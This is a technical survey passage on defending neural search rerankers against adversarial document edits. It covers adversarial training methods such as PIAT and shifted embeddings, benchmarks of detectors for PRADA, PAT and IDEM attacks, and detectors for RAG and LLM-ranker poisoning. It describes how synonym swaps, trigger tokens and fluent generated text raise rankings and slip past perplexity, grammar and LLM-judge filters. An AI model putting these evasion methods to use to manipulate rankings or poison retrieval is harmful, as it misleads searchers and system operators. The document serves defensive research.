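A recommender system provides the best evidence that a ranking certificate's limit can be close to the gain attacks achieve. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) certifies a ranker for newly added items against every edit to an item's packaging, such as its cover or title. At one setting, the certificate limits the gain from such edits to 7.5 points, 1.4 times the gain from the strongest attack found. Wu and colleagues did not publish a similar comparison for CertDR, so it is unclear how many of the queries CertDR failed to certify were vulnerable to synonym swaps.

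## Training rerankers on altered documents

CertDR's guarantee greatly reduces ranking quality. Adversarial training provides no guarantee but is meant to preserve ranking quality. The engineer attacks some of the training documents, adds the altered versions to the training data, and penalises the ranker if the alterations change the order of the results. Random-synonym training also alters documents, but without searching for the swaps that mislead the ranker most.

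*Robust Neural Information Retrieval* describes adversarial training as one of the most effective defences against attacks seen in training. But an attacker can choose a different attack, so a useful defence also has to work against edits the reranker wasn't trained on.

### The cost of finding altered documents

Ideally, the engineer would attack the current model at every training step, because examples that worked against an earlier version may no longer work. This is very slow with word swaps, because a search like PRADA's computes several gradients for each passage and then tests up to 20 swaps one after another. Ordinary training needs only one forward and one backward pass per passage.

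*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, published in late 2023, limited the computation by attacking passages for only 100,000 training queries, a tenth of the total. With ten passages per query, that is still a million searches, which would take one graphics card about three months even at the eight seconds per passage of Chen and colleagues' faster attack. The paper appears to run the searches once, before training, so the altered passages aren't updated as the model improves.

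Training on far fewer altered documents may achieve little. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) used a faster attack to make 7,000 and trained a bi-encoder to treat them as irrelevant. The same attack's success rate then fell by a relative average of 7.9 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent rate to about 46 per cent.

### Two sources of ranking error

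The 2023 paper's method, PIAT (perturbation-invariant adversarial training), starts by splitting a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

The natural error $R_{nat}$ is the share of documents that the model ranks incorrectly before any are altered. The boundary error $R_{bdy}$ is the share that it ranks correctly but that an attacker could lift by at least one place with permitted synonym swaps. Suppose a model misplaces three documents in a list of ten, and an attacker could lift four of the other seven. The natural error is 0.3, the boundary error is 0.4, and the total is 0.7. Ordinary training targets only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to attack.

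The boundary error is hard to measure because it depends on the correct rank of every document, which MS MARCO's sparse labels do not give. The paper therefore proves that the error is at most the share of documents whose rank some permitted word swap would change, whether or not the original rank was correct. Estimating this share requires no relevance labels, so PIAT can also learn from unlabelled documents.

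### Penalising a change of order

PIAT trains the ranker to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \lambda L_{nat} + (1-\lambda) L_{adv}$$

The clean loss $L_{nat}$ is small when the relevant passage scores well above the irrelevant ones. The invariance loss $L_{adv}$ is small when the model ranks a list in the same order before and after the attack. Training on $L_{adv}$ alone would not produce a useful ranker, because the loss would also be small for a model that sorted passages by word count, which one-for-one synonym swaps don't change.

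Ranks change in jumps, so the invariance loss uses scores instead. The paper tries three versions. One, based on a method called ListMLE, turns the scores after the attack into a probability for each possible order and penalises the model if the original order has become unlikely. With exponential weights, the loss for one query is

$$L_{adv} = -\ln \prod_{j} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \geq j} e^{s_k}}$$

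where $s_j$ is the score after the attack of the document that ranked $j$th before it. Suppose three documents score 2, 1 and 0. Their original order has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.72. If an attack raises the last document's score to 2.5, the probability falls to 0.06 and the loss rises to 2.81.

The loss is above zero even without an attack, and the model can reduce it by spreading the scores further apart. Some of PIAT's resistance could therefore come from wider gaps between neighbouring documents, which a small gain in score can't close.

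Plain adversarial training has no such term. It adds the altered passages to the ordinary training data, presumably as irrelevant examples. If an altered passage climbs from rank 60 to rank 20 but stays well below the relevant one, PIAT penalises the model, but plain training hardly does.

### How the weight changes the preferred model

Suppose model A has a clean loss of 0.20 and an invariance loss of 0.90, while model B has a clean loss of 0.35 and an invariance loss of 0.40. Model A ranks unaltered lists better, but model B is harder to attack. The table shows the weighted sum of the two losses for three values of $\lambda$.

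| $\lambda$ | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.39 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.375 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.36 | A |

The preference switches at $\lambda$ = 0.77, where B's disadvantage of 0.15 on the clean loss offsets its advantage of 0.50 on the other loss once both are weighted.

The paper set $\lambda$ to 0.5 in its main experiments, but this does not necessarily give the two losses equal influence. If all the scores in a list of 100 were equal, the ListMLE loss as printed would be ln(100!), or about 364, while the clean loss for one relevant passage against the other 99 would be ln(100), or about 4.6. The paper also varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8. Very high values made the ranker much easier to attack and barely improved its clean rankings. Very low values noticeably reduced clean quality and added little resistance to attack.

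### Results against synonym swaps

The paper tested its rankers on 1,000 MS MARCO passage queries. For each query, a PRADA-type attack altered nine of the 100 candidates, swapping up to 20 words in each. The table gives the results for BERT. It lists PIAT three times because the paper also tried invariance losses based on KL divergence, which compares the two sets of scores as probabilities, and on ListNet, which compares whole rankings.

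| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1 |
| Plain adversarial | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1 |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2 |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1 |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3 |

Plain adversarial training made the reranker more resistant to the attack but lowered its clean MRR by about 2 per cent, which is the expected trade-off. PIAT improved on ordinary training in both resistance and clean MRR, which the paper attributes to the unlabelled documents. The paper does not test the same invariance loss with randomly altered passages, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the attack.

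The MRR under attack is more informative than the success rate, which counts a rise of even one place as a success. The altered passages all started below the top ten, so they lower MRR@10 only by overtaking the relevant passage. The attack lowered MRR@10 by 0.061 for the ordinary ranker and by only 0.016 for the ListNet version. About 3,250 of the 9,000 altered passages still rose under the ListNet version.

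These results may overstate the protection against a determined attacker. The paper does not make clear whether the attack was re-run on each defended ranker or whether the tests reused passages altered to fool the undefended one. Reused passages would be an easier test, because a real attacker could look for swaps that work on the defended ranker.

Training for invariance can also teach a ranker to ignore swaps that change the meaning. When "toddlers" replaces "children" on the clinic's page, a good ranker should move the page up for a query about toddlers, but PIAT would penalise that move. Clean MRR did not fall, but it would probably not reflect such errors in the rest of the list, because only one passage per query is marked as relevant.

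### Shifting word vectors instead of words

A much cheaper approach leaves the text alone and alters the vectors that represent it. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) explains that words are discrete, so a training method cannot shift them slightly, but it can shift their embeddings. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) gives the formula for text, which in this section's notation is

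$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $L$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. If the embedding is (1, 2), the gradient is (0.2, −0.5) and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the new embedding is (1.01, 1.99). The model then trains on both the original and shifted embeddings. This requires roughly one extra forward and backward pass per step, but no search for substitute words.

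Lupart and Clinchant applied the method in 2023 to BERT-based first-stage retrievers, not to cross-encoders. It improved the retrievers' results on familiar and unfamiliar collections, and on queries with typos. These gains in ordinary search quality and tolerance of accidental errors do not show that the retrievers would resist an attacker who chooses synonyms. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes training retrievers on misspelt text alongside training on hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that look plausible.

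For cross-encoders, the best evidence on shifted embeddings comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter language model, to read a query and passage together and output one score. To shift the embeddings during training, they started from a random point near the originals, took one gradient step, and kept the result within a fixed distance of the originals. This training raised the average nDCG@10 across 12 test collections from 61.5 to 62.2 out of 100 but gave almost no protection against word swaps, possibly because replacing a word moves its embedding much further than the small shifts used in training.

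### Attacks that the training left out

Tamber and colleagues also trained the reranker on three kinds of altered text and tested each version on attacks it had not seen. "Simple edits" are random changes to characters and words, such as deletions and duplications. "Gradient swaps" replace tokens using HotFlip's method. "Context swaps" use words that another language model predicts from the surrounding text, so they are the closest of the three to synonym swaps.

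The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first among 100 candidates. The first three result columns show the average number of edits this took, with failures counted as 512, the maximum. The "sentence" column shows how often adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score, and the "query" column shows how often adding the query to an irrelevant passage moved it to first place.

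| Training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Context swaps | Sentence (%) | Query (%) | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| Gradient swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
| Shifted embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
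| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

Training on simple edits also made rerankers somewhat more resistant to context swaps. Attackers needed about 30 per cent more context swaps, compared with more than twice as many simple edits. At the strongest setting, the training cut the success rate of simple edits from 94.2 to 30.2 per cent, but that of context swaps only from 93.8 to 88.7 per cent. This partly contradicts Liu and colleagues, who write that defences against character edits typically fail against word substitution, and vice versa.

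Training on swaps gave almost no protection against insertions. After training on simple edits or gradient swaps, inserting an unrelated sentence raised a passage's score slightly more often than before. Training on insertions nearly eliminated that problem but made all three kinds of swap slightly easier. PIAT therefore probably does not protect against Karmakar and colleagues' single-word insertions or against inserted sentences, though the PIAT paper tested neither and leaves unseen attacks to future work.

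The combined version resisted both swaps and insertions and had the highest average clean score in the table, although its nDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries fell slightly, from 78.6 to 78.1. Training it took about 40 hours on four H100 graphics cards. It resisted insertions almost perfectly, but the test was fairly easy because Tamber and colleagues did not optimise the inserted text against the reranker, whereas EMPRA and CRAFT do.

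The numbers of swaps are far higher than an attacker could hide, since 88 swaps would leave little of an average 58-word passage. The table compares how hard the models are to attack but does not show whether training stops an attacker who changes five or six words. Tamber and colleagues also did not test PRADA's counter-fitted synonyms.

They used such a large budget because a weak search can make a defence look better than it is. For example, they attacked a bi-encoder they had trained heavily on simple edits. A search limited to 128 steps succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time, while a broader search with 512 steps succeeded 78.0 per cent. PIAT's results come from PRADA's limited search, so a more thorough search might succeed much more often than 36 per cent of the time.

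Using a larger language model does not remove the need for training on altered documents. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) used fluent, optimised text to manipulate the product rankings that several open-source language models produced. Tamber and colleagues compared three sizes of a reward model, which scores chatbot answers much as a reranker scores passages. Fooling the version with three billion parameters took the most edits, at 180 context swaps, compared with 118 for the eight-billion version and 111 for the one-billion version.

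## Detecting altered documents before they are ranked

A detector checks the candidates that BM25 retrieves so that the search engine can drop suspicious ones before the reranker scores them. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't change the reranker. A classifier trained on passages altered by PRADA detects nearly all such passages but misses almost every passage altered by attacks absent from its training data. Detectors that need no examples of attacks flag so many unaltered passages that they make the search results worse.

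### A benchmark of successful attacks

The main evidence comes from the public collection of altered passages that Chen and colleagues built. They attacked the MiniLM cross-encoder with PRADA, IDEM (which adds a generated sentence) and PAT (which adds several trigger words at the start of a passage). PAT resembles the token attack of Wang and colleagues, but its search also favours fluent text.

The dataset contains 164,041 altered passages, each paired with its original. For each query and attack, one passage was picked at random from ranks 51 to 1,000, and the altered version was kept only if it ranked higher than the original. About 144,000 of the pairs are for training, and the validation and test sets have about 10,000 each.

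They tried four kinds of detector:

- The term-spam detector is the filter by Zhou and Pei that Wu and colleagues had used to test PRADA. It looks for words that a passage uses unusually often.
- The perplexity detector flags a passage if GPT-2 finds its wording too unpredictable.
- The acceptability detector uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones in a collection of linguistics examples. It flags passages with a low acceptability score.
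- The trained classifier is a BERT or RoBERTa model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the original and altered passages themselves.

The first three need only a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to give the highest accuracy on the training pairs. The table shows the results when they used only PRADA's passages for tuning and training. Half of the test passages are altered, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

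| Detector | PRADA's passages caught (%) | Originals flagged (%) | Accuracy on PRADA (%) | Accuracy on PAT (%) | Accuracy on IDEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Perplexity | 69.8 | 17.9 | 76.0 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| Acceptability | 83.2 | 21.0 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 58.1 |
| BERT classifier | 92.0 | 2.1 | 95.0 | 54.3 | 51.8 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 99.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

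No threshold made the term-spam detector useful against PRADA. At the best threshold it flagged nearly nothing, and at a lower one it flagged 39.0 per cent of the original passages but only 35.1 per cent of PRADA's. PRADA's passages therefore looked slightly less like spam than the originals, perhaps because replacing a repeated word with a synonym reduces repetition.

*VerTox* (2026), which presents another attack on rankers, warns that simple perplexity filters can detect documents altered by repeated word substitution. The benchmark only partly supports this, because the filter that caught 70 per cent of PRADA's passages also flagged 18 per cent of the originals. Unaltered passages vary widely in perplexity. In *EMPRA*, originals ranked 51st to 100th averaged 37.3, and those from the bottom of the list averaged 50.5, not far below the detector's threshold of 55.9.

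### Why the trained classifier misses new attacks

The RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on PAT and IDEM was about 50 per cent, no better than chance, because it labelled practically every passage as unaltered. That label is correct only for the original in each pair. The classifier caught about 13 of PAT's 3,338 passages and none of IDEM's 3,472.

The classifier probably learned to recognise traces of PRADA's method, such as odd synonyms. PAT and IDEM add text without replacing any words, so they leave no such traces. A RoBERTa classifier trained on PAT also did poorly on PRADA, catching only 11.6 per cent of its passages.

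The acceptability detector was not trained on any attack, but the threshold set on PRADA also worked well on PAT. Across all three attacks, the detector was right 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 per cent for the RoBERTa classifier trained on PRADA. The acceptability detector did much worse on IDEM, whose sentences contain fewer errors.

Training RoBERTa on all three attacks raised its overall accuracy to 98.0 per cent. A search engine could keep adding new attacks to the training data, but each one might go undetected until someone had collected enough examples of it.

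### When altered documents are rare

Nearly all passages in a real candidate list are unaltered, compared with half in the benchmark, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose BM25 returns 1,000 candidates, of which three are altered. The acceptability detector wrongly flags 21 per cent of honest passages, or about 209 of the 997. It catches 83.2 per cent of altered ones, or 2.5 of the three on average. The share of flagged passages that are really altered is

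$$\frac{0.003 \times 0.832}{0.003 \times 0.832 + 0.997 \times 0.21} \approx 0.012$$

Only about one flag in 85 would be correct. On the balanced pairs, 80 per cent of the same detector's flags are correct, because the two groups there are the same size.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a detector on such a list. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for the acceptability detector.

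A detector that catches all three altered passages can wrongly flag only three unaltered ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, if half of its flags are to be correct. The assumption of three altered passages per query may also be too high, and if a list contains none, every flag is a false alarm.

### What detection does to the ranking

Chen and colleagues also ran the detectors on full candidate lists. For each of 3,489 test queries, they put up to three altered passages among BM25's top 1,000, removed whatever the detector flagged and had MiniLM rank the rest. The next table shows the results with detectors tuned or trained on all three attacks. The "strict" classifiers flag a passage only if its predicted probability of being altered is at least 0.99, instead of 0.5.

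| Detector | MRR@10 | Altered passages caught (%) | Originals flagged (%) | Relevant passages lost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 0.3919 | – | – | – |
| None, under attack | 0.3599 | – | – | – |
| Term spam | 0.1215 | 46.9 | 30.3 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.2734 | 49.3 | 26.2 | 0.31 |
| Acceptability | 0.3040 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | 0.3836 | 97.7 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, strict | 0.3852 | 96.8 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
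| RoBERTa with query | 0.3447 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa with query, strict | 0.3561 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The attacks lowered MRR@10 by 0.032, and filtering by acceptability lowered it by a further 0.056. Filtering with either of the other two untrained detectors lowered it by even more. When Chen and colleagues reset the thresholds to maximise MRR, all three detectors flagged almost nothing and caught at most 1.2 per cent of the altered passages.

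The strict RoBERTa classifier recovered about four fifths of the loss, and the strict BERT version did equally well, at 0.3856. Both were trained on the same three attacks used in the test, so the results show how well detection can work against known attacks. Even so, if three of 1,000 candidates were altered, the strict RoBERTa classifier would flag about 12 unaltered passages along with them.

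MRR may slightly overstate the benefit. For each query, the strict RoBERTa classifier removed an average of 0.40 altered passages ranked above the one marked relevant, but also 0.17 unaltered ones. Removing an unaltered passage ranked above the marked one also raises MRR, even if the removed passage was just as useful to the searcher.

### Why the detector should not see the query

Giving RoBERTa the query as well as the passage made it better at telling altered passages from originals, but MRR was 0.13 lower than with no detector. Since each query has about one passage marked relevant, this loss means the classifier discarded roughly one relevant passage in eight, even though it flagged fewer than one in 100 of the originals overall.

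Chen and colleagues explain that a detector with access to the query partly turns into a relevance model. Their training data makes this likely, because the original passages came from rank 51 or lower, where few answered the query, and the attacks made every altered version look more relevant. A close match with the query was therefore a good sign of tampering in the training pairs, and also in the test pairs, which came from the same ranks. In a full candidate list, unaltered relevant passages also match the query closely, so the detector could mistake them for altered ones. Adding such passages to the training data might reduce these errors.

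The term-spam detector seems to have a similar weakness. It discarded 0.74 relevant passages per query while flagging only 30 per cent of the originals, probably because relevant passages also tend to repeat the query's words. The perplexity and acceptability detectors discarded relevant passages at about the same rate as other unaltered passages.

A detector that reads only the document also saves computation, because the search engine can run it once, when it indexes the page, instead of for every query.

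### Detectors and human readers

Human judges accepted 85 per cent of PRADA's long documents and 45 per cent of its short passages as normal, but the RoBERTa classifier detected 99.8 per cent of the passages. A classifier can therefore easily recognise PRADA's edits even when they look natural to many readers.

The classifier had a large advantage because it was trained on 46,372 of PRADA's passages. PRADA always takes its synonyms from the same word vectors, so it probably favours certain unusual words, which a classifier can learn from so many examples. The classifier may also have learned formatting differences, such as changes in capital letters or spacing, if PRADA's code introduced any. Running the originals through the same code without changing any words would show whether formatting differences matter.

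Ordinary grammar checkers can be less sensitive than people. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of word-swap attacks, participants reported that 40.6 per cent of the altered texts contained errors that were not in the originals. The checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 per cent.

### Newer detectors

Most detectors from 2025 and 2026 are designed to protect systems in which a language model uses retrieved text to answer questions or rank products. They mainly check for added or rewritten passages, but some of the ideas could also apply to word swaps.

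*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) proposes a check on the tokens with the largest gradients, which affect the retrieval score most. The check masks these tokens and uses a language model to estimate how likely each one was in its context. The average probability was above 40 per cent in clean documents and below 15 per cent in poisoned ones. The check might also work against PRADA, which changes tokens with large gradients too. But PRADA substitutes synonyms, which usually fit their context better than tokens chosen only for their effect on the score, so the gap between clean and altered documents would probably be smaller.

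*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares the perplexity of two parts of a text, because perplexity tends to be more consistent within clean texts. This comparison should help detect text added in one place, such as PAT's trigger words. It may help less against PRADA, whose word substitutions can occur throughout a passage.

Other detectors use a large language model to assess the text. In *MIRAGE* (2025), GPT-4o-mini detected up to 100 per cent of documents altered by token-level attacks or crude insertions, but it misclassified fluent documents that imitated the style of genuine ones.

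*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score texts for persuasive techniques, such as attacking rival products or telling a story that leads to a recommendation. The system caught 89.6 per cent of one type of attack and 96.2 per cent of another, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent. On web passages from MS MARCO, it caught only 50.0 and 77.1 per cent of the same attacks. It flagged 1.9 per cent of texts stuffed with keywords, since these contain no argument. PRADA's synonym swaps add no argument either, so the system would probably miss them too.

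A language model judge can usually rate altered texts as more suspicious than originals and still catch few of them at an acceptable false-alarm rate. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-14B to judge product descriptions, some of which contained text that an attacker's language model had optimised against the ranker. In one version of this attack, the judge rated a random altered description as more suspicious than a random original 88 per cent of the time. With the threshold set to flag 6 per cent of originals, however, it caught only 22 per cent of the altered descriptions.

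Thresholds also transfer poorly between collections. Nimase and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of the unaltered documents in four collections, but it flagged 43 per cent in a fifth. They recommend calibrating filters separately for each collection and reporting how much of an attack's gain remains after filtering at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Attacks that produce more natural text

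Perplexity and grammar detectors depend on attacks producing awkward text, and newer attacks produce less of it. *Led to Mislead* compared the average number of grammar-checker errors with the average acceptability score from a language model.

| Text | Grammar errors | Acceptability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Tokens chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues | 5.6 | 0.2 |
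| PAT | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT, 70-billion-parameter version | 2.2 | 0.8 |

CRAFT's passages match the originals on both measures, so a filter based on either would have little to detect. The term-spam filter flagged them about as often as it flagged the originals. CRAFT's attack was both fluent and among the strongest in the experiments.

Attacks designed to avoid one check may lose some of their effect. When Yu and colleagues shortened their attack texts to the length of genuine product listings, a length check no longer caught them, but the share of attacked products reaching the top three fell from 51 per cent to between 17.5 and 19 per cent. At its strict threshold, the persuasion detector missed most of the shortened attacks that still worked.

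An attack may also make a document less fluent without making it stand out from other documents. The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) raised the perplexity of the documents it altered, but never above the highest value in the original corpus of about 50,000 documents. A filter strict enough to remove the 100 originals with the highest perplexity would still have missed most of the altered documents.

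Language models don't reliably catch misleading documents written by language models. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) used GPT-4o both to write false health articles and to check for adversarial content. The detector missed 82.9 per cent of the articles on one set of health questions and 94.3 per cent on another. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and might catch more, but attackers can use them too.

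*Led to Mislead* suggests comparing the rankings of independently trained rerankers and flagging documents that rank unusually high in only one of them. This could work especially well against word swaps, because only about a quarter of the passages that PRADA altered for MiniLM also rose under RankZephyr. But rerankers also disagree about unaltered passages, and *Led to Mislead* does not measure how many of those this check would flag.
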